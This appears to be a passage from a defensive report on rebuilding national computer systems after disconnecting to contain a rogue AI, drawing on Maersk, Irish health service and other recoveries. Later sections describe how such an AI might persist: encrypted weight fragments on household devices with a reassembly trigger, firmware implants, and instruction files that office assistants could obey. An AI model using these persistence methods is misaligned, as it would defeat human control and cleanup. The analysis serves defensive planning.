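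### What the Nordic countries are preparing

The Nordic governments plan for people to look after themselves at first, so that the authorities can concentrate on those who can't. In November 2024, Sweden began sending every household a booklet that advises people to be ready to manage on their own for a week. Norway also recommends a week's supplies, including 20 litres of water per person, while Denmark recommends three days' worth. These supplies would cover the opening stage of a network cut, but they would be much less useful in a three-month power cut, because few households can store enough water to last that long.

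National stocks last longer. Finland kept its reserves after the Cold War while its neighbours ran theirs down, and it aims to hold nine months of grain and five months of imported fuel. Norway is rebuilding its grain reserve and aims to have three months' supply by the end of the decade. Sweden set aside money in its 2026 budget for emergency grain stores in the north. These reserves would also help in a war or after a failed harvest, so they are easier to justify than spending that only prepares for a rogue AI.

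Norway has also strengthened customers' right to pay with cash in shops. Yet other fallbacks in the region are disappearing. Denmark's state-owned postal company delivered its last letter at the end of 2025, after letter volumes fell by about 90% in 25 years. A private company still delivers letters, but the government would now have far fewer postal workers to take paper instructions or ration books to every home.

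The people who know how to work without computers are also retiring. The US Environmental Protection Agency has estimated that about a third of the country's water operators will be eligible to retire within ten years. Their replacements may never have run a plant by hand, and some newer plants have no manual controls to learn on. Written instructions help, but operators also need to recognise the sound of a pump that is about to fail, which they learn mostly by working beside experienced colleagues. In January 2024, Sweden reactivated civil conscription, which lets the state call up people with experience in the rescue services or electricity supply. A register of retired operators would be a cheaper start, as long as younger staff practised with them while the retirees could still do the work.

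## How long organisations took to rebuild after destructive malware

Emergency stocks and paper records only have to last until technicians get the networks working again. The best evidence on how long that takes comes from organisations that lost most of their computers at once. Attackers caused four of the five cases below, and a faulty software update caused the fifth.

Recovery times are hard to compare because people mean different things by "recovered". A shipping company can take its first online booking within days and still be repairing systems three months later. Two dates therefore matter in each case: when the first core services returned, so that the organisation could do its main job again, and when nearly everything worked.

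### Maersk after NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya struck the Danish shipping company Maersk. It looked like ransomware, but paying the ransom did not restore the files. The attackers spread it through hijacked updates to M.E.Doc, an accounting program used by most firms doing business in Ukraine, and it reached about 7,000 companies. Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017* reports a talk by Andy Powell, who became Maersk's head of security after the attack. He said NotPetya crippled the network within seven minutes and did most of its damage within an hour.

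Maersk took much longer to disconnect. In a talk eight years later, covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025), Adam Banks, who led the response, said that shutting down the network of 16,500 servers and 65,000 user devices took six to eight hours, and that by then there was little left to protect. When a team checked the Copenhagen office, 8 of its 3,492 computers were working.

Banks first looked for a way to unlock the machines. Microsoft broke the encryption, but each machine needed separate treatment, so Banks decided to wipe them and reinstall everything. He thinks this saved eight to ten days. Maersk's mainframes, Linux servers and storage systems had not been infected, so technicians could restore data from backups. Finding the right backup was difficult, though, because the index was on an infected server.

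The hardest thing to replace was Active Directory, the Microsoft service that records every account in a company and what each account can access. Without it, a newly installed computer will start, but its user can't log in to the company's systems. Large companies keep copies of the directory on many servers, called domain controllers, which constantly update one another. Maersk had around 150, and NotPetya destroyed every one that was online.

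One domain controller in West Africa survived because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack. Banks places it in Lagos and says the company's jet collected the hard drive. Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in Wired places it in Ghana and says an employee carried the drive to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, which may explain why Banks names Lagos. Banks estimates that the drive saved up to four weeks. Powell said restoring the directory still took nine days.

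Meanwhile, technicians prepared a standard, clean version of Windows for the PCs. They trained sales and support staff to install it, which left the specialists free to work on the servers. The plan was to send the software to each office on USB sticks, but no shop had enough. Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte instead sent the files over their own networks to their local offices, where people copied them onto sticks.

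Accounts of how long all this took range from six days to three months:

- Maersk took online bookings again after three days, and Fortune (2017) reported that its dealings with customers were back to normal after six.
- The chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, as told in ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. According to CIO Dive, he thought this would normally take at least six months, and said that volumes had fallen by 20% in the meantime.
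- The chief executive, Søren Skou, told investors that most applications had returned over two weeks and that volumes were then back to normal (Maersk's *Q2 2017 Earnings Call Transcript* (2017)).
- The consultancy that helped with the work gives five weeks for the whole technology estate in Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation*.
- Banks says it was three months before the business was fully back online.

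These accounts mostly describe different stages of the same recovery. The best-known figure, ten days, is misleading on its own. If the directory took nine days, many of those PCs would have been of little use until the ten days were nearly over. Some applications evidently needed weeks more work.

The cost is less certain. Skou estimated $200–300 million, including lost revenue, extra running costs and rebuilding. The annual report put the loss at $250–300 million, according to FreshPlaza's *Maersk experiences increasing turnover on growing container market*. Banks's figure is $700 million without lost revenue, so the like-for-like gap is even larger, though he may be including later spending on security. The company's own accounts are the safer guide to the immediate cost.

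Banks also says that 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM joined his internal team of 2,000. Deloitte mentions only "130+" of its own staff, so either IBM sent nearly all the rest or Banks counted everyone who helped in a local office. If his figure is right, Maersk had about one person for every four PCs it reinstalled, and few organisations could get that much help.

### Ireland's health service and the key it was given

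The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services. In 2021 it had more than 70,000 devices at about 4,000 sites, with roughly 350 people to look after them. On 18 March, a staff member opened a malicious spreadsheet. Criminals then moved through the network until about 1 a.m. on 14 May, when they set off ransomware called Conti. The HSE discovered the intrusion that day, 57 days after it began.

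Hospitals began reporting locked systems at 2:50 a.m., according to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review for the HSE's board. By 10 a.m. the HSE was switching off all its systems. It also disconnected the national health network from the internet. Like Maersk, it needed several hours to contain the attack.

HSE managers told the reviewers that the ransomware had encrypted 80% of their systems. Investigators found traces of encryption on more than 2,800 of about 4,500 servers and on 3,500 workstations. The true numbers were probably higher, because technicians had rebuilt some machines before anyone could examine them. Even so, the ransomware may have encrypted only a small minority of the HSE's workstations. Most of the others became unusable because the HSE had shut down the servers and network they relied on. Clean machines would become unusable in the same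 way if a country disconnected its networks to contain a rogue AI.

The recovery began badly because the HSE had no list of what to restore first. It also had no offline copies of its network diagrams and no complete register of its applications, so staff had to work out which applications existed, who owned them and which servers they ran on, sometimes by asking the vendors. They restored the main directory of accounts within days. They also started on seven priority clinical applications, and the first hospital had its X-ray and scan system back after about a week. Later they switched to restoring everything one clinical service needed before moving on to the next.

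On 20 May the attackers gave the HSE a decryption tool, although the government had refused to pay the ransom of almost $20 million. Its specialists tested the tool and built a more stable version. Until then, staff had been restoring systems from backups, but the attackers had encrypted some of the online backups, and the HSE copied its data to tape only periodically. PwC concludes that without the tool the HSE would probably have taken considerably longer to recover and lost a significant amount of data, though how much longer is unknown.

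| Time since the attack | Servers decrypted | Hospital applications fully restored | Community service applications fully restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 47% | 48% | 40% |
| 2 months | 94% | 85% | 94% |
| 3 months | 100% | 95% | 98% |

By 21 September, 130 days after the attack, 1,075 of the 1,087 applications were working, but some still had problems. Staff had made more than 38,000 requests for help with email by then, over half of them after 20 July, when 94% of the servers were already decrypted.

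The attack cost the HSE €37 million in running costs and €14 million in capital spending in 2021, according to *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General. The full cost was higher, because these figures leave out the independent "voluntary" hospitals and the time staff spent keeping paper records and typing them up afterwards. The HSE estimated that it needed almost €657 million over seven years to improve its security, but much of that would pay for work it had put off before the attack.

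Recovery can be slow even when the defence mostly works, as it was at Ireland's Department of Health. The department's monitoring company spotted the attackers a day before the ransomware ran, and a newly installed security tool blocked most of the encryption. The department still shut down its email for six days. It regained its connection to the government's shared systems only after a month, once it had met the conditions of the office that ran them.

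### Costa Rica's two attacks

In April 2022, the Conti group attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and then other public bodies. The ministry took its tax and customs systems offline. On 8 May, the day he took office, President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency, and he later said the attacks had affected 27 institutions, nine of them severely. On 31 May, while the ministry was still rebuilding, the Hive group attacked the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals. The fund reported damage to about half of its 1,500 servers and to around 10,000 computers. It shut down its digital patient records, and doctors returned to using paper records.

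Costa Rica refused to pay the ransom, and the attackers did not hand over a decryption key. The ministry focused on restoring the systems that collect revenue. Online tax filing returned in mid-June, about eight weeks after the attack, and the customs system followed in late June, after nearly ten weeks. The social security fund restored its systems in stages over the following months.

Until the customs system was restored, officials cleared goods using paper forms and emailed spreadsheets, and containers piled up at the ports. The government paid many of its employees from old payroll records, so some teachers were underpaid. These procedures kept trade moving and gave the ministry time to repair its systems.

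Estimates of the economic damage are weak. Business groups put lost trade at about $30 million a day. Over the ten weeks without a customs system, that would total roughly $2 billion, or 3% of the country's annual output. This is probably too high, because much of the cargo was only delayed.

Spain gave Costa Rica software to block ransomware early on, and companies including Microsoft sent specialists. In March 2023, long after the main systems had returned, the United States announced $25 million to strengthen the country's defences.

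### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for a program that many large organisations run on their Windows machines. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed by then. Most crashed again each time they restarted, so their owners could not repair them over the network. The incident involved no malware, but it is the best test so far of how quickly people can repair millions of machines by hand.

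The repair was simple. A technician started the machine in a restricted mode, deleted one file and restarted it. If the disk was encrypted, the technician also needed a 48-digit recovery key, and some companies had stored these keys on servers that had crashed too. CrowdStrike reported that 97% of the affected machines were back online by 25 July, six days after the crashes, and about 99% after ten days.

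If every machine had needed 15 minutes of a technician's time, the repairs would have taken more than two million hours, or the work of about 44,000 people over six eight-hour days. The real figure was probably lower, because some machines recovered after several restarts and owners could repair others with automated tools. Nobody had to assemble such a workforce, because the machines belonged to thousands of organisations, and most had their own technicians, who could all follow the same instructions.

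Repairing the machines did not always restore service. Delta Air Lines took longer to recover than its American rivals, cancelling about 7,000 flights over five days, because its crew-scheduling software couldn't catch up with all the changes. Delta put its losses at $500 million. Parametrix, an insurance analytics company, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

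### Jaguar Land Rover's stopped factories

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), Britain's largest carmaker, discovered an attack at the end of August 2025 and shut down its systems worldwide. The shutdown may have limited the damage, but it stopped the factories. JLR has never published how many machines the attack affected.

The company first restored the systems that let it handle money and sell what it already had. On 25 September it announced that it could process more invoices, that its parts warehouse was returning to full operation and that it could register finished cars. The factories began to restart on 8 October, more than five weeks after the shutdown, and production was back to normal by mid-November, after about eleven weeks.

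JLR reported £196 million in direct costs from the attack for the quarter to September. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit that assesses the severity of cyber incidents, estimated that the attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations. The £1.9 billion figure comes from a model and includes JLR's own lost production. Many of the affected suppliers had no orders even though their computers worked.

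Some of those suppliers had only enough cash for a few weeks. Even with its computers repaired by specialists, JLR could restart its factories only if the firms that made the seats and wiring were still in business. JLR began paying suppliers earlier than usual, and the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to the company to keep its supply chain going.

### A working core in weeks, then months of repairs

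| Case | Machines affected | First core services back | Nearly everything back | Cost | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk, 2017 | 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers reinstalled | 3 days for bookings, about 10 for most machines | 5 weeks to 3 months | $250–300 million, or $700 million according to Banks | One surviving copy of the directory |
| Irish health service, 2021 | At least 2,800 servers and 3,500 workstations encrypted, over 70,000 devices cut off | About 1 week | 3 to 4 months | €51 million in 2021, not the full cost | The attackers' decryption tool |
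| Costa Rica, 2022 | About 750 servers and 10,000 computers at the social security fund alone | 8 weeks for tax, nearly 10 for customs | Several months | Perhaps $30 million a day in lost or delayed trade | Paper procedures |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | 8.5 million | Hours to days | 6 days for 97%, 10 for about 99% | $5.4 billion for large American companies | A known cause and a simple repair |
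| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Not published | Under 4 weeks for parts and invoices, over 5 for production | About 11 weeks | £196 million in one quarter, £1.9 billion across Britain | Cash and credit for suppliers |

In the four attacks, the first core services took between three days and ten weeks to return, and the rest took months. An organisation needs its directory of accounts and a few central servers before anything else can work. Restoring these few systems takes skill, but technicians can then reinstall ordinary PCs quickly because one clean copy of the software works on thousands of machines.

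The last stage, restoring applications, is the slowest because applications differ and the people who set them up may have left. At the HSE, local hospitals with unusual systems waited longer because the central team restored the national systems first. Staff also had to enter weeks of paper records, and the HSE reported that some data was permanently lost.

Recovery time seems to depend less on the number of machines than on how much the repairs differ between them. Technicians restored more than eight million machines in six days after the CrowdStrike update, whereas the HSE needed three months to decrypt a few thousand servers. A country whose organisations used similar systems, and kept accurate records of them, could therefore recover faster than these totals suggest. However, identical systems make it easier for a rogue AI to spread.

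Removing a rogue AI would demand more than most of these recoveries did. The CrowdStrike repair deleted only one file from each machine. The HSE decrypted many of its existing servers instead of reinstalling them, then checked them for signs of the attackers. This was reasonable after a criminal gang had given up, but an AI that adapts might hide somewhere the checks do not cover. Maersk came closer to what eradication would require when it wiped its Windows machines, but it relied on backups and a directory copy that it could trust. That trust would be harder to establish after months of undetected infection.

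The attackers were also easier to deal with than a rogue AI would be. PwC notes that the Irish attack would have been more severe if the ransomware had spread by itself or destroyed data on a large scale. NotPetya did spread by itself, but it could not change its methods once Maersk began rebuilding.

### What the victims got from the outside world

During all five recoveries, most other organisations were still working. The victims could buy clean machines, hire specialists, download software and phone unaffected suppliers. A country rebuilding alone would keep some of this help if its neighbours were free of the AI, but would have to bring it in by slower means. If every country had to rebuild at once, most of this help would disappear.

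Manufacturers ship roughly 250 million new computers a year, or almost five million a week. A single company can buy 50,000 without noticeably affecting supply for others. A country replacing ten million would need two weeks of the world's production, and would have to pay for the computers and get them through customs while its own banks and ports were struggling. In a global rebuild, replacing more than a billion PCs would take at least four years at the normal rate, and the factories would first need clean computers of their own. Both a country and the world would therefore have to wipe and reuse most of their machines, and save new ones for the places that mattered most.

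**Specialists** ran short even in the historical cases. When Banks phoned Microsoft on the day of the attack, its chief executive told him he was not the first to call. Banks could still borrow cloud engineers from companies that NotPetya had missed. The HSE had help from the incident-response company Mandiant and other firms, some of which worked for free, but PwC found that the HSE could not provide or hire as much technical support as its hospitals needed. In a national rebuild, foreign specialists could fly in, but thousands of organisations would ask for them, so the government would have to decide who got them. In a global rebuild, there would be no unaffected countries to send them.

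Maersk also relied on other companies' networks to distribute its **software**. During a national disconnection, those networks would also be down, at least inside the country. Foreign companies could send verified copies on disks or memory sticks, but even Maersk could not find enough sticks at short notice. Stockpiling them would be cheap. If one stick could serve 20 computers, ten million computers would need 500,000 sticks, costing perhaps €5 million. In a global rebuild, software makers would first have to show that their own copies were clean.

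**Calls to suppliers** were essential to Ireland's health service, the HSE, because some suppliers knew more about its applications than it did. Its email and networked phones had failed, so staff used mobiles, fax machines and face-to-face meetings. A nationwide disconnection might stop mobiles from working too. Suppliers abroad could still answer by satellite phone, but those inside the country would be hard to reach and would have their own machines to repair. If the whole world had to disconnect, a hospital would have to rely on instructions it had already printed or stored offline.

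The victims also relied on ordinary services. Maersk's jet could refuel and get clearance to land. Irish cancer patients could have radiotherapy at private hospitals whose systems still worked. JLR's suppliers could borrow from banks whose account records were intact. Neighbours might provide some of these services to a single country, as Australia and New Zealand did for Tonga, but nobody could provide them to the whole world.

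Two of the cases also depended on remarkable luck. Among a country's thousands of organisations, some would probably find a server that had been switched off at the right moment, and they could share its contents with others that used the same software. But most company directories are useful only to the organisation they belong to, so recovering one would rarely help anyone else rebuild. A rogue AI would also be unlikely to hand over the equivalent of a decryption key.

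### Spare labour and suspended rules

In some respects, a shared emergency would be easier to handle than an attack on one organisation. Maersk and JLR were under pressure to restore sales first because their competitors kept trading. In a national shutdown, nobody would lose customers to a rival that stayed online. Millions of office workers with little else to do could also help rebuild, as salespeople at Maersk did when they learned to install a standard version of Windows. The CrowdStrike repairs suggest that such work can be spread across thousands of organisations if the instructions are short and the same everywhere.

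Governments can also relax rules. A week after the attack in Ireland, the state confirmed that its insurance scheme covered doctors, nurses and midwives making decisions without their usual records and scans. The HSE let staff use personal email and devices. The army helped organise the response, and its information system could handle many teams working at once. Costa Rica's emergency decree let public bodies move money and sign contracts without the usual procedures, but it came about three weeks after the first attack. A country could prepare such measures in advance and bring them into force the day it disconnected.

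This argument is good for ordinary PCs but much weaker for central systems. PwC found that the HSE relied so heavily on a few key people that they became bottlenecks and probably lengthened the recovery. Only they understood certain systems, and too little was written down for others to take over their work. Within days, managers were worried about burnout and had to introduce rotas. Ten thousand volunteers would not have helped with a database that only three people understood, and their questions might have taken up those three people's time.

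Relaxing rules is also particularly dangerous when the intruder can copy itself. In Ireland, staff reconnected at least one possibly infected system before the security team had cleared it. A similar mistake with a rogue AI could undo weeks of work. Personal devices would be another obvious way for it to return. A government could safely suspend rules on procurement, working hours and professional liability, but it would need to enforce the rules on what may connect to the network more strictly than usual.

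Extra workers would help most if organisations planned beforehand how to use them. Organisations could add repair instructions to their dependency maps, then train people outside the core team to follow them. The HSE had to compile much of this information during the attack. When PwC reported in December 2021, the HSE had still not systematically collected the lists and procedures its staff had produced, so they might have had to start again after a second attack.

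## Finding clean backups, software and hardware

Maersk and Ireland's health service still had usable copies of much of their data, and equipment to restore them on. After a rogue AI had spread through a country, thousands of organisations would have to find such copies at the same time and show that the AI was not in them. Many would probably discover that their backups were unusable.

An intruder may have deleted the clean backups. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations, reports that criminal groups pursued "deliberate recovery denial" in 2025. Endigest, a service that summarises technical articles, lists backup systems among ransomware groups' current targets. A victim that can restore its own files has less reason to pay, and a rogue AI trying to survive a clean-up would also have reason to attack backups.

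Other backups exist but nobody has tested them. The backup program may have skipped a database that was in use, or encrypted everything with a key stored only on the lost server. A backup made after the intrusion may bring the intruder back. Even a complete, clean backup is useless if it needs a program or machine that no longer exists.

### The fire in Daejeon

On 26 September 2025, lithium-ion batteries caught fire at a data centre in Daejeon that ran 647 systems for the South Korean government. The fire destroyed 96 of them, and staff shut down the other 551 to protect them from the heat, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*. The government later raised its count of affected systems to 709.

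Most of the data survived. TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reports that 95 of the 96 destroyed systems had backups. This was partly good timing, since a new, unopened centre in Gongju had only begun storing Daejeon's backup data in August, according to Asia Business Daily's *No Major Chaos, but Public Anxiety Grows Amid Slow Recovery*.

The exception was G-Drive, where civil servants kept their working documents. The fire destroyed all 858 terabytes. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that about 191,000 people lost files, though other outlets printed figures from 125,000 to 750,000. The explanation was that G-Drive's storage was too large and too slow for an external backup. That may explain why there was no nightly copy, but it's a poor reason for having no copy at all. The data would have fitted on 48 tapes of 18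 terabytes each, and one fast tape drive could have filled them in about 25 days. Even if G-Drive could supply data at only a quarter of that speed, a first copy would have taken little more than three months.

Restoring the other systems was slow because they had nothing to run on. Only 28 of the 647 systems had standby servers ready to take over, and none of the 96 that burned did. By 21 October, 25 days after the fire, staff had restored 424 of the 709 systems (Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Fire Disruption*). Restoring them all took 95 days (Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*). Technicians could trust every copy they found because nobody had attacked these systems, but after an AI infection they would have had to examine each one before using it.

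Parliament set aside 392 billion won (roughly $270 million) for repairs, better recovery systems and a gradual move out of the Daejeon building. The interior ministry plans to have disaster recovery in place for 97 major systems by 2028 (한, 2026, *윤호중 행안장관, 국정자원 대전본원 점검…재해복구 체계 구축 속도*). It aims to restore the most important ones within an hour of a disaster. A standby server that continuously copies the live one is the best protection against a fire, but it would also copy an intruder within seconds. Defending against a rogue AI also requires older copies, stored where the live system cannot reach them.

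### The British Library had its data but nowhere to put it

On 28 October 2023, a ransomware gang called Rhysida encrypted or destroyed many of the British Library's servers. The British Library's *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024) reports that the Library had secure copies of its digital collections, but the gang had wrecked the servers it would have restored them to. The loss of those servers did more lasting damage than the encryption or the theft of 600 gigabytes of files. The Library could not confirm that its backups were usable until December. Technicians then began building new infrastructure, which they expected to finish in mid-April 2024, nearly six months after the attack. They had a head start because the Library had approved and bought the equipment before the attack.

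Even then, staff could not restore much of the old software, because some programs were no longer supported by their makers and others would not run on servers with modern security. The main system for managing the collections was one of the programs lost. Staff also had to check each set of data before putting it on the new servers.

The last services took years to return. The Library restored its records of British doctoral theses in July 2026. Its archive of British websites followed on 26 October 2026, almost exactly three years after the attack, and so far readers can search only material collected up to December 2022. British Library's *UK Web Archive restored* (2026) explains that the data had survived, but technicians had to rebuild the systems for reading it from scratch.

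A hospital or a bank would probably need less than three years, because it would have more money and more reason to hurry. Some of the Library's delay also came from its choice to modernise while it rebuilt. But many public bodies have software as old as the Library's, and they would be rebuilding during a national shortage of technicians. The Library also kept its email, payroll and finance systems throughout, because outside companies ran them in the cloud. A national disconnection might cut off those systems too.

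Technicians can't be sure which backups are older than an intrusion unless they know when it began, and they may never find out. Shortly after midnight on 26 October, two days before the attack on the Library, its monitoring system blocked suspicious activity. Staff investigated, found nothing obviously malicious, reset a password and unblocked the account. The Library now thinks this was the gang looking around before the attack, but the gang deleted so many records that probably nobody will ever know exactly when it got in.

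### How old a backup has to be

The time between an intrusion and its discovery is called the dwell time. A backup is clean if it is older than the intrusion, so its age at the moment of discovery has to exceed the dwell time. If dwell times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of *m* days, the probability that a backup *L* days old is clean is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*L*/*m*)

An exponential distribution means the chance of discovery is the same every day, however long the intruder has been there. If an organisation's oldest backup is 90 days old and the mean dwell time is 30 days, *P* = 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. If the mean is 180 days, *P* = 1 − e^(−0.5), or only 39%.

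Most services need several systems at once. A hospital pharmacy, for instance, may need the patient register, the prescription database, the stock system and the login server. If ten linked systems each independently have a 95% chance of having a clean backup, the chance that all ten have one is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

| Mean dwell time | 90-day-old backup of one system is clean | All ten are clean, if independent | Age needed for 95% on one system |
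|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 99% | 89% | 60 days |
| 30 days | 95% | 60% | 90 days |
| 180 days | 39% | Under 0.01% | 539 days |

The independence assumption is probably too pessimistic for systems on the same network. An intruder that enters once and spreads within hours reaches all ten systems at nearly the same time, so if a 90-day-old backup of one is clean, the others probably are too. With a 30-day mean, the chance that all ten backups are clean therefore lies between 60% and 95%. The assumption fits better when the systems belong to different organisations that the AI entered separately. The calculation also assumes that the 90-day-old backups exist, are complete and can be read.

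Mandiant (2026) measured a median dwell time of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. It attributes the rise largely to intruders who hide in devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls, which ordinary monitoring often misses. Ten years earlier the median was 146 days, according to Fixed Intel. In an exponential distribution the median is about 0.69 times the mean, so a median of 14 days corresponds to a mean of about 20, the first row of the table.

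Spies stay much longer. Endigest reports an average of 122 days for espionage cases and for North Koreans who took remote IT jobs under false identities. With that average, a 90-day-old backup would be clean 52% of the time. If 122 days is the median, as some other summaries say, the probability falls to 40%, close to the figure in the bottom row.

These figures cover only intruders who were eventually caught, nearly all of them human. Nobody has measured the dwell time of a rogue AI. One that copied itself as fast as it could might give itself away within days, while one that stayed quiet could remain hidden for much longer, as spies do. To prepare for the second kind, an organisation needs backups about 18 months old. Many keep daily copies for only a few weeks and monthly ones for perhaps a year, so they would have to keep some copies longer, though a few extra sets of tapes are cheap.

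Restoring from an old backup loses the data recorded since it was made. A hospital that restored everything from an 18-month-old copy would lose 18 months of diagnoses, and a land registry's records would show houses as still belonging to people who had sold them.

### Restoring data without the programs around it

Technicians can avoid most of that loss by restoring only the data from the most recent backup and taking the programs from the maker's original files, or from a copy old enough to be clean. A plain table of patients, for example, can be wrong, but it can't start a process or open a connection by itself.

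Data and programs are often mixed together. Databases contain small programs that run whenever a record changes, spreadsheets contain macros, and a server's settings may include scripts that run every night. Technicians therefore have to export the records into a simple format, such as rows of text and numbers, and load them into a freshly installed system that rejects anything else. This takes work for every application, and someone has to understand how each one stored its records.

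The intruder may also have changed the data. Altered bank details or drug doses would pass any filter that checks only the format. Comparing a recent copy with an old one reveals what has changed, and staff can check a sample of the changes against paper records or the other party's records. A bank, for example, can ask a customer to confirm a balance. Nobody could check every record, so organisations would have to choose those where an error could kill or financially ruin someone.

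**Hashes** help technicians check files that should not have changed. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters whatever the file's size, and altering a single letter of the file changes the code completely. If an installation file gives the same hash today as it did two years ago, it is the same file. An organisation can put the hashes of a million files in one list and print the hash of that list on a sheet of paper. But a matching hash proves only that a file has not changed since the first hash was calculated, so if that was after the intrusion, the match does not show that the file is clean. The technician must also calculate the new hash on a clean machine, because an infected one could display a false match.

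Backups need protection from deletion. An **offline** copy, such as a tape on a shelf, can be reached from the network only while it is in the drive. An **unalterable** copy stays connected, but the storage system prevents anyone, even an administrator, from changing or deleting it before a set date. This is more convenient and protects against an intruder with stolen passwords, though one who controlled the storage system's software or clock might get around it. The British Library's new design includes both kinds. If a system was already infected when it was backed up, either kind of copy will preserve the infection.

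Technicians check backups in an **isolated recovery room**, which has its own computers and network and no outside connection. They load a backup, search it for known traces of the intruder, then start it and watch for days to see whether it tries to contact other machines or change its own files. They then take out only the data. The equipment in the room has to be cleaner than anything it tests, and whoever carries a disk out must be sure that it contains nothing else.

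These rooms could easily become a bottleneck. Ireland's health service had 1,087 applications. If each needed three days in the room and the room could test ten at a time, the checks would take 326 days. With forty at a time, they would take 82. The testing time and room capacities are invented, but at similar rates a country would probably need hundreds of these rooms, or would have to skip the test for systems it could rebuild from original files.

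### What an AI leaves in a backup

Most of this advice comes from dealing with human criminals and their malware. Some of the ways an AI differs from them make cleanup easier, and others make it harder.

A rogue AI's weights are large and do nothing until a program runs them, so a backup containing a 13-gigabyte weight file is dangerous only if something also starts the model. Many uncompromised computers hold open-weight models, so finding one is weak evidence that the rogue AI was there. Technicians can search for files of that size and compare their hashes with those of published models. But even a small change to the weights changes the hash, and an AI could split the file into encrypted pieces that look like ordinary archives. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that spreads the pieces across many household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the model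 when people seem to be relaxing their guard.

The small program that would assemble the pieces of the weights is more important to find than the pieces themselves. It is also the hardest to find by searching, because it could be a few lines in a list of nightly tasks. The best defence is to carry over no programs from the old system, so that any surviving pieces have nothing to assemble them.

An agent that rents access to a company's model is harder to exclude. Its 50 kilobytes of text are easy to overlook, since a terabyte of backups has room for 20 million files of that size. The text contains no macros and will pass through a filter that accepts only plain text. It too does nothing until a program gives it to a model, but many offices now have AI assistants that read their documents and can act on what they find. If such an assistant took the file as instructions, it could restart the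 agent in a cleaned office without human help.

So the rule that data cannot act holds only as long as no AI is reading it. Organisations would have to keep AI assistants away from restored documents for some time, or let them read the documents but give them no means of sending messages, running programs or writing files. This would be inconvenient, because the assistants could be a great help in sorting through old records.

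### Firmware below the operating system

Wiping a disk and reinstalling the operating system removes everything that was on the disk but leaves the firmware, which is software stored in the machine's own chips. When the machine starts, firmware on the main circuit board runs first and then loads the operating system, so whatever controls that firmware can interfere with each new installation. Disks, network cards and the small management computers inside servers also have their own firmware.

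Attackers have already hidden malware in firmware. In 2018 the security company ESET described LoJax, malware that hid in a PC's start-up firmware and wrote a program back onto the disk each time Windows started. It survived reinstalling Windows and even replacing the disk. In 2021 the Iranian company Amnpardaz found malware in the management chip of Hewlett Packard servers. When a technician tried to update an infected server through its own menus, the malware blocked the update and falsely reported that it had succeeded.

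A PC's start-up chip often holds only 32 megabytes, so a 13-gigabyte AI model would need about 400 such chips. One chip could still hold a small program that fetches the model's weights from elsewhere, or an agent's 50 kilobytes of text. While the network is down, such a program can't fetch the weights and may show no sign of its presence.

The *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (2018), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommend that a machine accept only updates that carry the maker's cryptographic signature, detect changes to its firmware or essential settings, and be able to restore a good copy by itself. These protections depend on a root of trust, a small piece of code or a chip that later software cannot alter. Machines that follow the guidelines would be much quicker to clean because they could check their own firmware at each start. But the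 guidelines are not binding on private companies, many older or cheaper devices fall short of them, and a stolen signing key would undermine the protection.

For other machines, a technician can open the case, clip a programming device to the chip and overwrite its contents without relying on anything the machine reports. If this took 15 minutes per machine, ten million PCs would need 2.5 million hours of work, or about a month for 10,000 technicians. The procedure would clean only the main chip, and there may be no practical way to read or rewrite the firmware of the disk and the network card from outside.

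### Can anyone trust the compiler?

An organisation with clean hardware could rebuild its software from source code, the form in which programmers write it. Experts can check source code for tampering, but the computer runs machine code, which a program called a compiler translates from the source. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how an attacker could exploit this translation step.

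1. The attacker changes the compiler so that, whenever it translates the login program, it adds a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice the change.
2. The attacker therefore adds a second change. Whenever the compiler translates a new version of itself, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this source once and then deletes the changes from it.

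From then on, the source of both the login program and the compiler is clean. But people use the existing compiler to build the next one, so the secret password survives every rebuild. Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust a program by reading its source, and that the same trick could work at lower levels, down to the hardware.

Intruders have done something close to this. In 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had broken into the computers that the company SolarWinds used to build its network-management software. The attackers' program swapped a source file for a malicious one during compilation, then put the original back. Up to 18,000 customers installed the compromised software, which carried the company's genuine digital signature.

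David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, worked out a test for Thompson's attack, called diverse double-compiling, and gave a formal proof of it in his 2009 doctoral thesis. It requires a second compiler from a different origin. Call the suspect compiler *A*, its source *s* and the second compiler *T*, and write *X*(*s*) for the program that compiler *X* produces from *s*. The tester first uses *T* to compile the source, which gives *A*₁ = *T*(*s*). This new compiler contains different machine code from *A*, because *T* translates in its own way, but it should behave exactly as the source prescribes. The tester then uses it to compile the same source again:

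*A*₂ = *A*₁(*s*)

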